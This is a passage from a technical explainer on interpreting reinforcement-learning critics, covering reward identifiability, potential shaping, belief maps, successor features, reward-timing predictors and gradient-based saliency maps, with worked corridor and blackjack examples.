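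The calculation also attributes every error in the critic's values to rewards, even when the error is about probabilities, as it was for the blackjack agent that Yau and colleagues trained on a small data set. Suppose that taking a card from some hand goes over 21 with probability 0.3, but the agent estimates 0.5 from its data. Going over gives a reward of -1, the hand is worth 0.2 on average otherwise, and there is no discounting. The critic learns $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.4$, while the true value is $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 0.2 = -0.16$. With the true probabilities, the calculation gives an implied reward of $-0.4 - (-0.16) = -0.24$ for taking a card. The game has no such penalty, and the -0.24 comes entirely from the agent's overestimate of the risk of going over.

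In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) take an agent's action values, policy and rewards as known and solve instead for the transition probabilities that would make those values correct. This method could recover the exaggerated risk in blackjack if one critic held enough information, but one critic usually doesn't. When transitions are random, their guarantees for finite environments require action values for at least as many reward functions as there are states.

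One reward function can be enough to recover the transitions if the result of every action is certain, but states with equal values can still be impossible to tell apart, like $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the example behind Theorem 1. Letcher and colleagues recovered the transitions of FourRooms, a small grid world, almost perfectly with one goal when moves were certain, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. An ordinary critic trains on a single reward function, so in a game of chance, its values alone aren't enough to tell whether an error comes from the rewards or the probabilities.

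### What behaviour alone reveals about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. Results on this problem show how much remains unknown about the rewards without the values, and therefore what a critic adds to a policy.

Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Designers exploit this when they add extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. The extra rewards can also produce unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

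Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the added reward is the change in a potential that rises towards the goal, riding towards the goal earns extra reward and riding away loses it, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. The optimal policies stay the same in every environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

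The optimal policies stay the same, but the value of a state under any policy becomes $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. If the potential in the corridor with the full chest is 0.5 at K and 0 elsewhere, leaving A gives an extra $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and leaving K gives an extra $-0.5$. The values of A and C stay at 0.81 and 1, but the value of K falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Watching the agent walk to the chest would not reveal these extra rewards, but someone with the critic's table, the policy and the transitions could calculate both.

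The extra rewards would matter if the corridor changed. Suppose a wall is added after K, so that the episode ends there. An agent rewarded only at the chest would have no reason to walk to K, but an agent that still gets 0.45 for the step from A to K would. An observer couldn't have distinguished these agents by their behaviour in the old corridor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated exactly how much is missing. They assume an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so that it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. For such an agent, the policy and the value function $v$ together fix the reward:

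$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_x P(x \mid s,a)\, v(x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, which $v$ includes. The policy alone does not constrain $v$. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of the 10 states. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

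This formula doesn't directly apply to a PPO agent's actor and critic, because it assumes the policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. The simpler formula $r = V - \gamma P V$ holds even when the policy is bad. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that inferring a reward from behaviour always requires a model of how the policy relates to the reward, and that no simple model fits people well.

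*IQ-Learn* shows why it matters where the values come from. In that work, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) learn action values from an expert's demonstrations and then convert them to rewards with what they call the inverse soft Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Here $V^\pi$ again includes a bonus for randomness. Garg and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward function. They also report that the rewards they recovered correlated strongly with the real ones. But demonstrations don't determine the action values, since shaping changes those values without changing the behaviour, so the method relies on its penalty on rewards to select a set. A critic trained on real rewards doesn't have this problem, because its values already depend on the shaping potential.

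Extra information can replace the missing values. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same rewards but sufficiently different discount factors or environments reveal the rewards up to a constant. Kang describes an older solution from economics, which assumes that one action in each state has a known reward. In a study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, because the cost of a new engine was known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, more broadly, it is enough to know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In a game where standing still never gains or loses points, always standing still would be such a policy.

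Without such information, more data doesn't help identify the rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results to continuous states and actions and finds the same limit, that rewards can be identified only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that the optimal policy has no chance of reaching.

The following table assumes exact values and known transition probabilities for every action. The last three rows follow from theorems by Skalse and colleagues.

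| What is known | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The value of one state | nearly everything about the rewards behind it |
| The values of all states | which rewards the policy collects, and how much each action earns |
| The values of all states and the policy | how each state's average reward divides among actions and next states |
| The action values and the policy | how each action's average reward divides among next states |
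| A policy with a bonus for randomness, but no values | how each action's average reward divides among next states, and any potential shaping |
| All optimal actions, but no values | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Values and policies provide different information, so neither can replace the other. In the fork with the red and blue rooms, for example, knowing the value of every state does not replace knowing the policy.

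Shaping also makes it harder to interpret a critic that may be wrong. The gap between implied and true rewards, $(I - \gamma P)e$, has the same form as potential shaping with $\Phi = -e$. Suppose a critic outputs 0.81, 0.4 and 1 for A, K and C. It could be underestimating K by 0.5 in the ordinary corridor, or it could be exact in the corridor with the extra rewards. The implied rewards are 0.45, −0.5 and 1 in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of the rewards the agent received or access to the environment that gave them.

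A record of how the values changed during training would not be enough to identify the rewards behind them. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its action values. Given the same experiences, both agents make identical updates at every step, and if their policies depend only on differences between action values, they choose actions with the same probabilities. A researcher needs the starting values or the rewards themselves to tell the two agents apart.

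## Belief maps, successor features and predictions of future reward events

To divide a value among future states, we need to know how often the agent is expected to visit each one. Yau and colleagues record this in what they call a belief map while the agent learns. For an agent that has finished training, a researcher can estimate the visits by running it, or train new networks to predict them. Some of the resulting lists of future events describe what the critic has learned, including its mistakes, while others describe only what the agent will encounter.

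### Belief maps

The belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ is a table with one entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry estimates how often the agent will visit that pair after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The map doesn't change how the agent learns. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the program also updates the map, using the same step size, the same recorded step and the same next action:

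$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*)\,\right]$$

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*)\,\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest current value in the next state, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. The second line has the same form as the first, with this table in place of the reward.

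In the corridor with the key and the chest, the agent has only one action in each state, so the map for A needs just three entries:

| After pass | Visits to A | Visits to K | Visits to C | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After the second pass, the map for A does not include the chest, and the value of A is still 0. The map therefore explains both the wrong estimate on the second pass and the correct one on the third.

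Yau and colleagues prove that this always works for tables. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be a table of the reward for every state-action pair, and let $\mathbf{H}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R}$ be the sum of each entry in the map times the matching reward. Their Theorem 2 states that if the map and the action values both start at zero, then $\mathbf{H}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{R} = Q(s,a)$ for every pair after every update. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are 0. Suppose the equation holds before some update. Only the entry for the visited pair changes, and its new map gives

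$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{H}_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)\cdot\mathbf{R} &= (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\cdot\mathbf{R} + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}\cdot\mathbf{R} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*)\cdot\mathbf{R}\,\right] \\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*)\,\right] \\
&= Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The published version of this step omits the $\gamma$ in front of $Q(s_{t+1},a^*)$, but the supplement's proof for a related algorithm, double Q-learning, includes it. The argument also holds only if each state-action pair has a fixed reward. Blackjack does not meet this condition because the same move can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

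A wrong map can still give the right total. In the corridor, only the chest gives a reward, so a map for A with 5 visits to A, none to K and 0.81 to C also gives the right total of 0.81. We can trust the real map because it went through the same updates as the values.

The guarantee fails for deep networks. Yau and colleagues explain that networks start with random weights, so the equation is already false before the first update. Starting the map and value networks with outputs of zero would not restore the guarantee, because the induction step also fails. The two networks have separate weights, so a correction for one state changes their outputs for other states in different ways. The induction step would still hold if the values and the map were linear functions of the same fixed features and used the same updates.

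Another problem is the size of belief maps. Taxi, a small game about delivering a passenger, has 500 states and six actions. Its table of action values has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has nine million.

### Results in blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on 500,000 games. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking another card showed that the agent would keep drawing until its total was high. The map peaked at 20 because every face card counts as 10.

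They also compared belief maps with forward simulation, which runs the finished agent many times from one state and records what happens. They did this for the agent that stopped drawing too early after training on too little data, using a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. The map gave going over 21 more weight than it had in the simulated games, because the map was learned from the same limited data as the action values.

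A map can also differ from a simulation when neither is wrong. In cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Yau and colleagues grouped the possible values of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed into 162 states. Repeated simulations from one exact start always followed the same path, but the map was spread over many states. They believe this is because the agent sees only which state it is in, and each state covers many exact starts with different paths.

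In the taxi task, the map at the start of a trip showed several overlapping routes. These narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi advanced. Subtracting one action's map from another's shows which future visits account for the difference between the two actions' values. In one state, this showed that a worse action would leave the taxi stuck in place. Maps from a deep network were similar but fuzzier.

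Yau and colleagues consider their method best suited to small problems. For larger ones, they suggest mapping a few meaningful concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of all states.

### Fitting successor features to a finished critic

A belief map has to be learned from the start of training. For a critic that is already trained, we can instead estimate future state visits from its policy and then find the rewards that best explain the critic's outputs.

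We begin by choosing a list of events, such as picking up the key or opening the chest. The feature $\phi_j(s)$ is 1 if event $j$ happens as the agent leaves state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The successor features of a state are the expected discounted totals of these features:

$$\psi_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_j(S_{t+k})\,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced them to help agents move between tasks. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of the successor features:

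$$r(s) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(s) = \sum_j w_j\,\psi_j(s)$$

An agent that knows its successor features can therefore evaluate its policy under new rewards just by changing the weights. To explain a critic, we work in the other direction. We freeze the policy, so that it stops changing, and estimate $\psi_j(s)$ by running it from many states. We then record the critic's output in those states and choose the weights that minimize

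$$\sum_i\left(\hat V(s_i) - \sum_j w_j\,\psi_j(s_i)\right)^2$$

The weight $w_j$ is an estimate of how much reward the critic's outputs imply for event $j$.

In the corridor, we can use three events, leaving A, leaving K with the key and leaving C with the chest's reward. The successor features of A are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, those of K are 0, 1 and 0.9, and those of C are 0, 0 and 1. The critic's outputs of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 give three equations:

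$$\begin{aligned} w_A + 0.9\,w_K + 0.81\,w_C &= 0.81 \\ w_K + 0.9\,w_C &= 0.9 \\ w_C &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

The only solution gives the chest a weight of 1 and the key a weight of 0, as it should.

Now suppose we sample only A and K. The last equation disappears, and any weights with $w_A = 0$ and $w_K = 0.9\,(1 - w_C)$ fit perfectly. A weight of 0.9 for the key and 0 for the chest fits as well as the truth. Visiting A and K a million more times would not help. Regression software often settles such ties by preferring small weights, but here that leads to wrong answers:

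| Rule for choosing among perfect fits | Key | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0.90 | 0 |
| True rewards | 0 | 1 |

The chest is further away than the key, so its reward is more heavily discounted and it needs a larger weight to explain the same outputs. A preference for small weights therefore favours the earlier event, which is often a means to the later one, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the critic values the key for itself. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs a sample that includes states where one event is expected without the other, such as C, where the agent has already left the key's cell. Such states may be hard to find when the events always occur together, as reaching the coin and reaching the wall do in CoinRun.

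If we give every state its own event and sample every state, this regression is the same calculation as the implied reward and always fits perfectly. A shorter list of events can fail to fit, which shows that those events cannot fully account for the critic's outputs. Suppose again that the critic outputs 1 for K instead of 0.9. With only the key and the chest on the list, the weights are 0.055 and 1, and the fit misses the critic's outputs at A and K by about 0.05. With only the key on the list, its weight is about 0.96, and the fit is just as close at A and K but misses the output at C by 1.

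The regression also gives wrong reward weights when the critic is wrong about probabilities. In the earlier blackjack example, the agent estimated a 50 per cent risk of going over 21 when the true risk was 30 per cent, and its value for taking a card was −0.4. Running the policy gives the true 30 per cent, so if the other outcomes keep their average of 0.2, going over must have a weight of $(-0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.2)/0.3 = -1.8$ to match the critic's output. The real reward for going over is −1. A belief map for the same agent would show the agent's own estimate of the risk, 50 per cent, and the real penalty of 1.

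The successor features must describe the critic's own policy. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) learns similar predictions from match data to explain the value of players' actions, and cautions that they hold only for the behaviour in the data. *π2vec* (2023) estimates the successor features of a chosen policy from logged data, which could remove the need to run the agent again.

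Each event also needs a fixed reward. Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so "collecting wood for the first time" has a fixed weight, while no single weight fits every instance of "collecting wood". *VaDar* (2026), which learns a separate action value for each subgoal, handles a similar problem by letting the weights depend on which subgoals are complete.

### The contribution of a single event

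If we know the real rewards, we don't need to fit any weights. We can define an event's contribution to a value as its reward times its discounted expected occurrences:

$$c_j(s) = r_j \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{event } j \text{ at step } t+k \mid S_t = s)$$

At A, the chest contributes $1 \times 0.81$ and the key contributes $0 \times 0.9$. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) show that such contributions add up to the agent's action value if exactly one event on the list happens at every step and each event has a fixed reward.

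Their method estimates the probability of each event at each future step, for a policy that has finished training. It learns to predict the discounted number of times an event will occur within one step, two steps, and so on. The training target for each prediction is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, plus the discounted prediction at the next state for a horizon one step shorter. For example, subtracting the nine-step prediction from the ten-step one and undoing the discount gives the probability that the event happens at the tenth step.

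Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a version of the Taxi task with fuel and traffic. The taxi gets 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 point per move and 100 for running out of fuel, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of failing and wasting fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and not picking up the passenger until about step 18, a change of plan that the action values alone would not have shown.

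The researchers checked the predictions against exact probabilities. The mean squared errors were below 0.001, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel was 0.17 for the actions the agent chose and 0.34 for the others. At 100 points per failure, an error of 0.17 changes the expected reward by 17 points, more than the reward for a pickup. The explanation of a particular decision could therefore be badly wrong even though the average errors are small.

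These predictors learn from what happens in the environment and never use the critic's outputs. The contributions therefore add up to the true value, and they explain the critic's value only when the critic is accurate. They don't explain any difference between the critic's value and the true one.

### Temporal Reward Decomposition

Towers and colleagues trained a network to predict directly when rewards will arrive. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single output for each action with $N+1$ outputs. The first $N$ are the discounted rewards expected at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the expected total of all discounted rewards after that.

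The drone can fly down past four coins or up to a treasure chest. With $N = 4$, the outputs for flying down are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), which add up to 3.52, and the outputs for flying up are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26).

At A, the method can also distinguish the two corridors. With $N = 2$, the outputs there are (0, 0, 0.81) if the chest gives the reward and (0, 0.81, 0) if the key does. But the outputs show only when a reward comes. At the fork with the red room and the blue room, both rewards are one step away, so the outputs are the same whichever room the agent is heading for.

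Each output has its own training target. Writing $q_i$ for the output for the reward $i$ steps ahead and $q_N$ for the last output, the targets are

$$\begin{aligned}
q_0(s_t,a_t) &\rightarrow R_{t+1} \\
q_i(s_t,a_t) &\rightarrow \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s_{t+1},a^*) \qquad (1 \le i \le N-1) \\
q_N(s_t,a_t) &\rightarrow \gamma\left[\,q_{N-1}(s_{t+1},a^*) + q_N(s_{t+1},a^*)\,\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The loss is the mean squared error against these targets. A reward expected five steps from now should be four steps away after the next step, so each prediction is trained towards the next state's prediction for one step sooner. The targets add up to the usual Q-learning target. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the outputs, but the separate outputs did not converge to the right rewards. This is expected, because every way of splitting the right total gives the same sum.

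They applied the method to existing agents for the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A new network first trained on the old agent's recorded experience and then played the game itself for four million steps. An extra term in the loss pulled its choices towards those of the old agent. With $N = 25$, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
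|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

In one Space Invaders scene, a network with $N = 40$ predicted rewards eight or nine steps apart. The predictions were sharp for the next two rewards and spread over several steps for later ones. This fits the game, where the agent can shoot only periodically and the distant future is uncertain.

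The last output can still account for much of the value, because it combines all rewards predicted after the fortieth step into one number. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these games, it would contain 67 per cent of the value if every step gave the same reward. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping several steps into each output to look further ahead, though this makes the timing less exact.

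### Whether a retrained critic explains the original

The retrained networks' total values were close to those of the original agents. This is some evidence that the retrained networks' predictions also apply to the original agents, but the same total can come from different rewards. The retrained networks learned by playing the game themselves, so their predictions describe the rewards they expect from their own play, and their scores suggest that they play somewhat differently from the original agents.

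More training may also remove the mistakes we want to explain. If someone retrained the blackjack agent with plenty of games, the new network would learn the true risk of going over 21, so its predictions would not explain why the old agent stopped drawing early.

For an existing critic, it is better to freeze the actor and train only the new predictor, using experience from the frozen policy. If the predictor's total matches the critic's output across many states, and running the policy confirms that both are accurate, the predictor gives a good answer to the future question. Both then estimate the same expected rewards, even if they compute them differently. Where they disagree, the predictor can't explain the difference.

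None of this shows how the old critic calculates its value. It could respond only to a torch above the chest while the new predictor responds to the chest itself, and both would be right in every training level.

### Making the agent use the predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, argue that separate predictions can't properly explain an agent's preferences, because the agent may not use them. Their solution is to build the agent so that it has to. One network predicts the future totals of features that a person has chosen, and a second network calculates the action value from these predictions alone:

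$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\left(\hat\psi(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\hat\psi$ holds the predicted totals and $\hat C$ is the second network. To explain why one action has a higher value than another, the method divides the gap between their values among the differences in their predictions, and the parts always add up exactly to that gap.

The explanations revealed some flaws in the agents. In cartpole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was close to the right edge. In the mirror-image situation, close to the left edge, it pushed left again, towards the edge. The explanation showed that it gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to the edge. In Tug of War, a strategy game with two lanes, the agent lost because it hardly defended the bottom lane. It preferred its chosen action mainly because of the damage it expected to do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found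 that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

The restriction did not make the agents worse at these games, but someone has to choose useful features before training, so the method can't explain a critic that already exists.

It also does not guarantee that the features in an explanation are reward sources. In the corridor, a second network that multiplied the predicted visits to the key by 0.9 would give the right values at A and K. The explanation "the value comes from the expected key" would be faithful to that network's calculation, even though the reward comes from the chest.

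### One predictor for each reward source

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate predictor for each reward source, such as a goal or a dangerous object. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but do not affect its choices. The target for source $c$ is

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) \rightarrow |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

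The maximum makes this different from an ordinary action value for one source. Each prediction is computed as if the agent will take the best actions for reaching that source, even if the agent is going somewhere else. Suppose the agent tried both rooms during training but now always goes left at the fork to the red room. The red and blue predictors each give 0.9 at the fork, which adds up to 1.8, but the value there is only 0.9 and none of it comes from the blue room.

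In their first experiment, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent of its size at 0.99 but 0.1 per cent at 0.5. So these predictors measure how strongly nearby sources could affect the agent, and their outputs are not parts of the agent's value. Actions chosen using the combined predictors matched the agent's choices 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the predictors' outputs reached 76 per cent.

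A second experiment, in Crafter, came closer to dividing the value. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained 15 predictors on the agent's own actions, with the same settings as the agent. Over nine test runs on one map, the predictors' combined total differed from the agent's value by a root mean square of 3.13 per cent. The agreement is good, but it tests only the total. The diamond gave a reward of 50, and every other achievement gave at most 1. Close to the diamond, a predictor for another achievement could be wrong by that achievement's whole reward and change the total by only about 2 per cent.

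In the first experiment, 86 per cent of participants who saw the explanations correctly predicted both of the agent's next two routes, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw none. But someone can predict a route by knowing which objects the agent avoids, without knowing how much each object contributes to the value.

### Forward simulation

Anyone with a simulator and the agent's policy can estimate contributions without training another network. They run the agent many times from the same state, record each reward with its source and delay, and average the discounted amounts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) partly automates this by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each component separately. It then uses simulated runs to break the action value down by component and time.

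*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) used simulated consequences to explain why an agent chose one action over another. Lin and colleagues object that such explanations are not connected to how the agent itself calculates its preferences. This objection matters most when a critic's estimates are wrong, because simulated rewards correctly identify what an accurate critic's value represents, however the critic calculates it.

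*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs even less access to the agent. It infers the agent's intentions from observed actions and states, without the reward function or internal workings. The user suggests possible goals and checks how well they fit the behaviour. This can help explain an agent whose internal workings nobody can inspect, but it can't show whether a critic's value represents those goals.

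In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) combine simulation with the critic's outputs. From the current state, their program draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates each different action once, and repeats this from the resulting states. This produces a tree of possible futures labelled with rewards and critic values. They tested the program on a PPO agent that controls traffic lights, using trees three decisions deep.

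Three decisions cover 15 seconds of traffic. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so if every step gave the same reward, the rewards in the tree would make up 3 per cent of the value at its root. The other 97 per cent would come from the critic's values at the ends of the branches, which are single numbers that aren't broken down into rewards.

In one test, Gozlan and Goldman blocked a lane beyond the range of the traffic sensors. The agent's input still showed light traffic in that lane, and the agent strongly preferred to keep the current signal. In the tree, another signal led to less waiting, and the program advised the operator to intervene. The advice was useful, but the simulator included the blockage, which was missing from the critic's input. The delays in the tree were therefore a better forecast of the traffic than the critic could make, but a poor guide to what the critic's value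 represented.

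## Gradient and perturbation maps over a critic's output

Gradient and perturbation maps give each part of the agent's current view a number for its effect on the critic's output. Researchers usually draw these numbers over the screen as a saliency map. The maps use the critic's own calculation, whereas an accurate prediction of future events can list the rewards behind a value without it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these maps as explanations of why an agent chose an action, but the same methods work on a critic.

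### The plain gradient

Let $x$ be the critic's input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel. The simplest map gives input $i$ the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial \hat V(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The partial derivative of the critic's output with respect to input $i$ is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients for training, finds all of these rates in one backward pass through the network.

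For example, suppose the corridor's critic has two inputs. The input $k$ is 1 if the agent has the key, and $c$ is 1 if the chest is in view. Having the key is worth 0.3 when no chest is in view, because the agent sometimes finds one later. A chest without a key is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 1. This function fits all the cases:

$$\hat V(k,c) = 0.3k + 0.7kc$$

When both inputs are 1, the gradient is $0.3 + 0.7 = 1$ for the key and 0.7 for the chest. These add up to 1.7, but the output is only 1, so they aren't shares of the value.

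The gradient can also be 0 for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering the input to 0 would lower the output to 0. A critic's output could level off in the same way as health increases, if any amount of health above some level were equally good.

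### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a path. We choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black screen. We then move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat V\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These parts always add up to $\hat V(x) - \hat V(x')$. To prove this, let $h(\alpha) = \hat V(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

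$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial \hat V\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $\hat V(x) - \hat V(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the integrated gradients. The proof needs $\hat V$ to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, as standard networks do.

In the example, we can use "no key, no chest" as the baseline. Both inputs then equal $\alpha$ along the path, so

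$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.7\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.65, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 0.7\alpha\, d\alpha = 0.35$$

The parts add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent, and recommend checking the total against that difference. With their formula, 20 points give a total of 1.035 here and 300 points give 1.002.

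Even when the parts add up to the right total, they do not show which objects give reward. The key gets 0.65 of the value, but only the chest gives a reward. If the agent has the key and no chest is in view, the key gets the whole output of 0.3, which represents a chest the agent may find later.

Different reward sources can also produce identical maps. Suppose the chest is empty, but opening it drops a coin out of view, and the coin gives the reward on the same step. The critic could learn exactly the same function, so every map of it would be the same.

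### Dependence on the baseline

Changing the baseline changes the division, even though the critic and the input stay the same:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Key | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, no chest | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Key, no chest | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chest, no key | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is correct for its own comparison. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near 0, such as a black image. Such a baseline is harder to find for a critic. A black screen may never have appeared in training, so the critic's output for it could be arbitrary. An output of 0 doesn't guarantee a neutral input either, since rewards and penalties may cancel. In the last row of the table, the baseline has an output of 0 but already contains the chest, so the chest gets no credit.

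One response is to average over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines, the parts add up to the output minus the average baseline output. With ordinary game screens as baselines, the map would show why the critic's value for this state is higher or lower than average. This is a clearer comparison than one with a black screen, but it still depends on which game screens we choose. The straight line between two screens also passes through half-transparent mixtures that never occur in the game.

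We also have to choose the path. If we add the key first and then the chest, the key gets 0.3 and the chest 0.7. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the main guarantees of integrated gradients, including the correct total, but may treat interchangeable inputs differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and gives sets of conditions under which it is unique. These conditions justify a rule for dividing the output, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

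### Blurring part of the screen

A perturbation map changes one part of the picture and records how the output responds. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version that uses blur. For a screen $I$ and a position $(i,j)$, the altered screen is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole screen, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and fades towards 0 around it, so only that region becomes blurred. This makes the position of an object there less certain, without adding the sharp edges of a grey square. The critic's map is half the squared change in its output:

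$$S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V(I) - \hat V(\Phi(I,i,j))\right)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered screens for an 80-by-80-pixel image.

Squaring the difference removes its sign, so a treasure that raises the critic's output by 0.4 and a trap that lowers it by 0.4 both score 0.08. The unsquared difference is better for tracing a value to rewards and penalties because it keeps the sign.

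When the agent has the key and the chest is in view, the methods give these results:

| Map | What it measures | Key | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in output per unit of a very small change | 1 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | share of the difference from "no key, no chest" | 0.65 | 0.35 |
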